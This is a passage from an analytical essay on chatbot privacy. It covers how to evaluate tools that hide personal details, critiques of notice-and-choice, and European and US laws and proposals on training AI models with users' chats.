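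The dummy tool must also be believable. The Illinois News Bureau describes work by the psychologists Simons and Boot, who argue that giving a comparison group something to do is not enough if its members expect less benefit from it. Someone who plays an action game as "brain training" may expect better attention than someone who does crosswords, and that expectation alone could produce a difference. A tool that underlines "please" would soon look broken, so its designers would have to choose plausible phrases and ask people what they expected it to do. Calling a tool AI can also affect how people judge their own performance. Hsu and colleagues cite studies in which people thought they performed better because an AI was adapting a game or puzzle to them, when no such AI existed. In EDIT, one group was told that AI would help and the other was not.

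A dummy privacy tool creates an ethical problem that a dummy feed slider largely avoids, because people might disclose more if they believe the tool protects them. Researchers could tell participants afterwards that the tool was a dummy, let them withdraw their text, and remove personal details before anyone else reads it. Or they could give people invented details to protect, as in the study with the panel, but people may take less care with a stranger's phone number than with their own.

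Studies should count both the personal details people typed and the details that remained after editing. The first count shows whether having a control encouraged people to say more, as the paradox predicts, and comparing the two shows how much the tool removed. If a tool hides 40% of the details but its presence leads people to type 67% more, they disclose about as much as they would have without it (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1). People who don't know which group a transcript came from should do the counting, or at least check a sample of it.

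To test what others could infer, researchers could give the final transcripts to a current model with web access and ask it to identify each person, as in the re-identification tests with census records. They could then show participants the remaining details and the model's guesses, and ask which details they would have removed. That would help distinguish the free editors who overlooked something from those who didn't mind sharing it.

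Participants may also try to give researchers the answer they seem to want, which psychologists call a demand effect. How much this matters probably depends on the measure. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, as EDIT's participants were. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their responses to tasks such as dividing money and judging a moral dilemma. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* gives more reason to worry about reported feelings. Some people are especially able to shape their own experience to fit what a situation seems to require. Suggestion could change these people's reports of the pleasant tingling called ASMR, but this trait did not explain classic visual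 illusions. A feeling of control is probably more like the tingling, so a count of removed names deserves more trust than a control rating of 4 out of 5.

Ratings also need many more participants than these studies had. A rule of thumb for comparing two averages is

people per group ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, and *d* is the smallest difference the study should reliably detect. In EDIT *s* was about 0.9. To detect half a point, researchers need about 52 people per group, so EDIT's groups were large enough for that. To detect the 0.16 points that separated suggestions from free editing, they need about 500. Rescriber's 12 testers and the ten students with the panel were far too few for anything but a very large effect.

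The sessions were also short. EDIT's participants spent a median of 19 minutes on the whole study and saw the editing tool only once, at the end. Hsu and colleagues gave people a feed for one minute. Over months, people could stop reading the underlined details, or they could learn to leave such details out of their messages. Their trust might also grow with each week that passed without a problem, whether or not the tool caught everything. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow the same people through repeated conversations and occasionally plant a detail that the tool is set to miss.

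## Whether interactive controls rescue notice and choice

People might stop reading underlined details after months of use, and critics have long raised a broader version of this concern about privacy policies. They have four main objections to notice and choice: people lack the time to read notices, nobody can manage privacy one decision at a time, no notice can be both clear and complete, and choice shifts work and blame from companies to users. The critics had websites in mind, so a slider, an item-by-item review or a switch might avoid some of these objections.

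### The time it takes to read

Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Lorrie Cranor what would happen if everybody read the privacy policy of every website they visited. As Tkacik (2017) recounts in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, they estimated in 2008 that this would take the average internet user 244 hours a year, or about ten minutes for each of roughly 1,460 websites, assuming people read each policy only once a year.

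Almost no one tries to read privacy notices. O'Connell and Church, in *No One Reads Privacy Notices. So Why Do We Have Them?*, used freedom of information laws to get traffic figures for the websites of UK public authorities. One visitor in 200 opened the privacy notice, and those who did spent an average of 48 seconds on the page, enough to read at most 5% of it. People may be more careful with a company than with a public authority, but companies' notices can be much longer. Linklaters' *Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them* puts the average for large technology companies at 27,000 words, nearly two hours of reading. The law firm partly blames enforcement, since regulators in the UK and EU have fined companies for leaving things out.

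Chatbot users don't report reading much either. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users, recruited without mention of privacy. On a 1-to-5 scale, they averaged 2.38 for reviewing a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, and 2.30 for feeling well informed about its data practices before using it. They had even less confidence that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly (1.98). In the survey, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their settings after a conversation, but none of the ten students in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' first session opened the settings. The survey participants were mostly young, highly educated volunteers from social media, so the figures may not hold for other users.

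Shorter notices would not help people who don't believe them. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) and found that information about security and privacy rarely influenced which tools they started using. Participants often thought it incomplete, ineffective or not credible, and judged tools by rough signs such as popularity. Because of their doubts, they later limited what they used a tool for, and some stopped using one. They wanted evidence from outside the company, such as independent evaluations.

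Item-by-item review shortens the notice, since Laura Benton can see in a second that a tool has highlighted "epilepsy". But Adanonymizer's testers spent 11.5 seconds on an edit, and at that rate, editing 20 messages a day would take Benton about 23 hours a year. The highlight also shows her only what she is about to disclose, and she still has to check the policy to learn who may read it and how long the company keeps it. An account switch takes even less time to use, but finding out exactly what it covers can mean reading several more documents.

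### Managing privacy decision by decision

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) objects to leaving privacy to individual decisions. The law gives people rights, expects them to weigh the costs and benefits, and treats their consent as justifying nearly any use of their data. Solove thinks these rights are necessary but can't achieve everything the law expects of them, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Solove Paper on Privacy Self-Management vs. Paternalism*. Too many organisations collect data for a person to deal with each one, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless separately.

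A tool on the user's device could work better than switches for someone who deals with many companies. Each switch applies to one company, and Benton would have to learn the side effects of each. A browser extension that masks names could in principle work the same way with every chatbot.

Neither solves the problem of combination. Benton decides about each detail when she sends it, but the risk depends partly on messages she hasn't written yet. A tool could warn her that a detail that seems harmless would be revealing alongside earlier ones, but only if it kept a record of everything she had already told each company. A slider reduces the number of decisions by relying on other people's average ratings. With Adanonymizer's averages, it would hide Benton's diagnosis before her name.

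Solove would not consider better design enough. According to Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, he argues that even rational, unmanipulated people would fail to manage their privacy well, because the task never ends and "does not scale". This is a convincing argument against expecting people to manage all their data, but a less convincing one against a tool that helps them protect a few of the most sensitive details. If Benton keeps two names and a hospital out of a provider's records, a hacker who steals those records will learn less, even if Benton has failed to protect her data elsewhere.

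Some of these decisions, however, are not really the user's to make. Susser's *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* notes that privacy choices often involve a social interest, and that individuals should not be making such decisions. When Benton pastes in an email from Carol Reyes, for example, a review tool prompts only Benton to decide what to do with it.

### Clear notices and complete notices

Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed the theory of contextual integrity, calls another difficulty the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for people to understand, but a short one leaves out details that could change their minds. The one-line label on ChatGPT's training switch doesn't mention that a thumbs-up can let OpenAI train on a conversation even after the user has opted out, and listing every exception would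 turn the label into another long notice.

In *Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem*, Walsh, Piwek and Ramokapane (2026) also argue that data practices have become too complex for any notice to convey. They add that companies use different words for the same function, and that notices must both inform users and protect the company legally, with the legal purpose usually taking priority. They call the result "regulatory theatre" because it makes data collection look legitimate without giving people any real power. *Grand Challenges for Research on Privacy Documents*, a report from a research seminar, likewise concludes that privacy documents mainly serve companies' compliance needs.

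Chatbot settings have inherited confusing vocabulary. Companies call similar modes "temporary", "incognito" or "private", and "delete" does not always mean the same thing.

Whether a control has the same conflict of purposes depends on who makes it. OpenAI wrote the label on its training switch and benefits when people leave it on. Rescriber was built by researchers, who get no legal protection from a highlighted word and so have no reason to make it vague. If a provider added the same highlights to its own chatbot, it would gain a record that the user had seen a warning before pressing send.

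A slider has the worst form of the paradox because a single position is clear only because it leaves out nearly everything. Item-by-item review partly avoids the paradox by describing the message rather than the company. It can show every word Benton is about to send, but not everything a model could infer from them.

Walsh and colleagues recommend that designers start from the fact that people decide quickly, using simple cues. Cao and colleagues' participants decided this way when they relied on popularity, which is a poor guide to what a company does with chats. A seal from an independent evaluator would be just as quick to read, and it would be more informative than popularity if the evaluator could inspect the company's systems.

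### Who does the work and takes the blame

Law professor Woodrow Hartzog doesn't think more control is necessarily good for people. *Privacy the dark side of control*, in IAI News, argues that companies use the appeal of personal control to shift the risk of data collection onto people who are badly placed to judge it, and that "control in excess of our abilities is broken." In *Privacy as Contract?*, Hartzog and Solove (2026) also oppose enforcing privacy notices as contracts, arguing that contract law rests on much the same model of individual control that has already failed in privacy law.

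Better tools could strengthen this objection. If Benton had only a long policy to go on, few people would blame her for not knowing what happened to her diagnosis. If a panel had highlighted "epilepsy" and she had pressed send anyway, the provider could say she chose to share it, and even if the panel had missed the word, the provider could say she had a chance to check. Such a choice may mean little, since Yan's participants who wrote their own rules approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked to approve.

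Warnings can also shift responsibility to users. Christakis, writing for the IAPP, cites the European Data Protection Board's report on ChatGPT for the view that telling users not to share sensitive information is not enough on its own. Even Gemini's on-screen warning about human reviewers leaves users to take precautions themselves.

Solove now calls most privacy consent fictitious and argues that it should give companies less legitimacy and come with duties that consent can't waive (summary quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*). For example, Benton's click could let a company use her diagnosis to write the letter, but the company would still be responsible for storing the letter carefully. An interface can't create such duties, so the law has to answer this objection.

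Controls might even make that answer less likely. *Ban Cookie Banners*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that cookie banners have crowded out more substantial reforms by creating an illusion of protection. It is too early to tell whether chatbot controls will do the same.

### The case for keeping notice and choice

Defenders of notice can point out that much of the evidence against it concerns documents people were supposed to read long before they needed them. In a small study of Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' panel, students responded to warnings about the message they were sending but mostly ignored the panel's general information about privacy. This result fits the complaint that people can't use a notice that arrives too early.

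Susser's main point is that notices can be useful even without any choice attached. A user who learns that staff may read chats might decide not to confide in a chatbot, even if no setting prevents staff from reading them. O'Connell and Church consider whether an "informed minority" of readers might protect everyone else. This idea has some support in the case of chatbots, since King and colleagues could compare six companies' practices only because the companies had published them.

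Standard formats would make such comparisons easier, as one did for Privacy Bird's testers. A standard line for chatbots could state whether the company trains on chats, how many days it keeps them and whether staff may read them. One of Christakis's ten recommendations is a standard notice about human review, shown in the chat window. Experience with P3P suggests that companies would need a legal duty or a strong incentive to take part, and that someone would have to check the accuracy of what they published.

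The hardest point for critics is that people want different things. Solove accepts that paternalistic rules deny people the freedom to make choices about their data even more directly than meaningless consent does. Some users want a chatbot that remembers their illness, and some are happy for a company to learn from their chats. A complete ban on either would overrule them. This is a good reason to let people choose, but it doesn't settle what companies should do with the data of people who never make a choice.

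### What happens when the user does nothing

Laws and proposals differ most on this point. The table compares how they treat training on chats, which providers turn on by default more often than any other use of chats.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Can a provider train on a chat if the user does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Providers say yes; the legal basis is disputed |
| EU member states' proposed changes | Negotiating position | Yes, until the user objects |
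| California's opt-out signals | In force; a duty on browsers starts in January 2027 | Yes; the signals cover selling and sharing data |
| Maryland's limits on collection | In force | Unclear |
| US model chatbot bill | Introduced in Congress and seven states | No |
| Sealed Mode | Academic proposal | No, within that mode |

### Europe

The GDPR already requires that, by default, a company process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This does not in itself rule out training on chats, because a company can name improving its models as one of its purposes. The interface then needs an unticked consent box, or perhaps only an opt-out if the company relies on legitimate interest. The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, but it defines these as services that distribute users' content to the public, so it may not cover the settings of a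 private chat.

The member states' position of October 2026 would keep the opt-out. According to KIberblick, people would have a right to object to any use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis. Chatbots would need an objection button, which could look much like today's training switches. The rules would be stricter for health data and other sensitive categories, which would be allowed in training data only if they were there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This duty would apply even if the user never changed a setting. It is debatable, though, whether a diagnosis is there incidentally when the company's product invites people to ask about their health.

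The member states also rejected a plan that would have saved people many decisions. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the European Commission's plan to let people make cookie choices with one click that would last six months, or save their preferences once in the browser. Civil society groups disliked most of the package but welcomed this part, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany and France opposed it, warning of damage to the European economy. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) reports that the member states dropped the provision from their text in June after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role.

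The right to refuse cookies with one click remains, as does a four-month wait before a website may ask again. Germany thought three months was enough, and voted against the whole position along with Austria and Estonia. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government led the negotiations, said the changes would make compliance cheaper and encourage innovation, according to White.

Parliament could still restore the browser signal. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The campaign group noyb judged that 248 from the centre-right EPP group would weaken privacy.

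The browser signal concerned cookies, so it would not have stopped a chatbot provider from training on chats. But a similar signal would suit chatbots. A browser could send every provider a request not to train on the user's chats, and Benton would no longer need to find a different switch at each company.

### California and Maryland

In California, a business that sells personal information, or shares it for advertising across websites, must already treat a browser's opt-out signal as a valid request to stop. Starting in January 2027, the Opt Me Out Act, sponsored by the state's privacy agency, will require browsers to offer a setting that sends this signal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2024, objecting to its mandate on operating system makers, but signed the narrower one in October 2025.

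The signal would change little for chatbots. All five companies in Christakis's study say they don't sell users' data, and the signal doesn't cover a company's own training. California law also doesn't count agreement as consent if a company got it through a manipulative interface. This could matter for pop-ups that make accepting easier than refusing, but not for a switch that is on by default when the company never asks users to agree.

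Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, relies less on the user. Companies may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product a person asked for. They may collect sensitive data, including health data, only when strictly necessary, and they may not sell it at all. These limits apply even if the user consents, so they come close to what Hartzog and Solove want.

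They fit a chatbot awkwardly, however, because a company can't control what people type and needs the whole message to answer it. The limits would have more effect on what an agent fetches on its own, such as a passport number for a domestic flight, and perhaps on how much a memory feature saves. Neither state's law would protect Benton, who lives in Arizona.

### The model chatbot bill

Three American advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, wrote a bill specifically for chatbots. They released it on 9 December 2025, according to EPIC's *Privacy Daily* (2025). By late January more than 70 organisations had endorsed it, including consumer, labour and child-safety groups. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) describes them as spanning the political spectrum.

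The June edition of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would change training on adults' chats from opt-out to opt-in and ban training on minors' chats. The request for consent would have to be separate and in plain language, and refusing would have to be at least as prominent an option as accepting and take no more steps. Accepting general terms or continuing to use the chatbot would not count as agreement. Providers probably could no longer treat a thumbs-up as permission to train on a conversation, either.

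Other parts of the bill would apply whatever the user chose. Providers could not sell chats or use them to select or customise ads, and could not keep them for more than five years unless the law required it. That cap would not shorten either of the two storage periods that Anthropic applies to Claude. A provider could not offer a worse service to people who refuse to let it train on their chats, so Google would probably have to let them keep their chat history. Users could sue over violations.

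Two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a version of the model bill in Congress on 9 July 2026, and legislators in seven states have introduced others, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). Fairplay's summary of the House bill mentions training limits only for minors' data, so it may be weaker for adults than the model bill. The House bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it by then.

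The drafters expect resistance from industry groups, which have sued over other technology laws, and say they wrote the bill to survive constitutional challenges. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan warns that rules about "inputs" and "outputs" may miss the hidden steps in between, such as a chatbot's notes to itself, which may contain facts retrieved from memory. Zweifel-Keegan also says many developers believe that the more a chatbot protects privacy, the less it can do. If they are right, some users who refuse will get worse answers even if the provider doesn't penalize them.

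### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes protecting the most sensitive conversations by design, through a Sealed Mode. This would be a separate, clearly labelled part of a chatbot, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". The provider would not train on these conversations, show ads in them or use them to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete them quickly and let staff read them only in exceptional cases, with a record of the access. The chatbot could still remember a user's health information between conversations, but in a separate profile that the user could inspect and delete.

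A temporary chat mainly limits what the chatbot saves. Sealed Mode would also limit what the company's staff and systems can do with the text while they have it. Christakis wants providers to enforce this partly through technology, and points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests on servers that Apple designed so that it can't access or keep the data. An independent body would also have to check the provider's claims, for example through a certificate or a regulator's seal. This addresses the doubts of Cao and colleagues' participants, who wanted to hear from someone other than the company.

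Providers would lose some training data and some ability to spot abuse or a user in danger, though Christakis allows narrow exceptions for safety. There is evidence of demand in a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, which Christakis cites, where 45% of over 2,000 American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. But some of those people might object to the separate health profile too. Christakis says the recommendations still need testing.

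The mode would also depend on users recognising which conversations are sensitive. Someone describing a panic attack might well open "Health & Wellbeing", but Benton, who is writing to her manager about shifts, would probably use the ordinary chat. Software on her own computer could detect the diagnosis and offer to switch modes before she pressed send.

The model bill could also stop a company that really had sealed its health conversations from saying so. It prohibits providers from suggesting that a chatbot's answers are equivalent to a licensed professional's, and it treats any claim that chats are confidential as such a suggestion.
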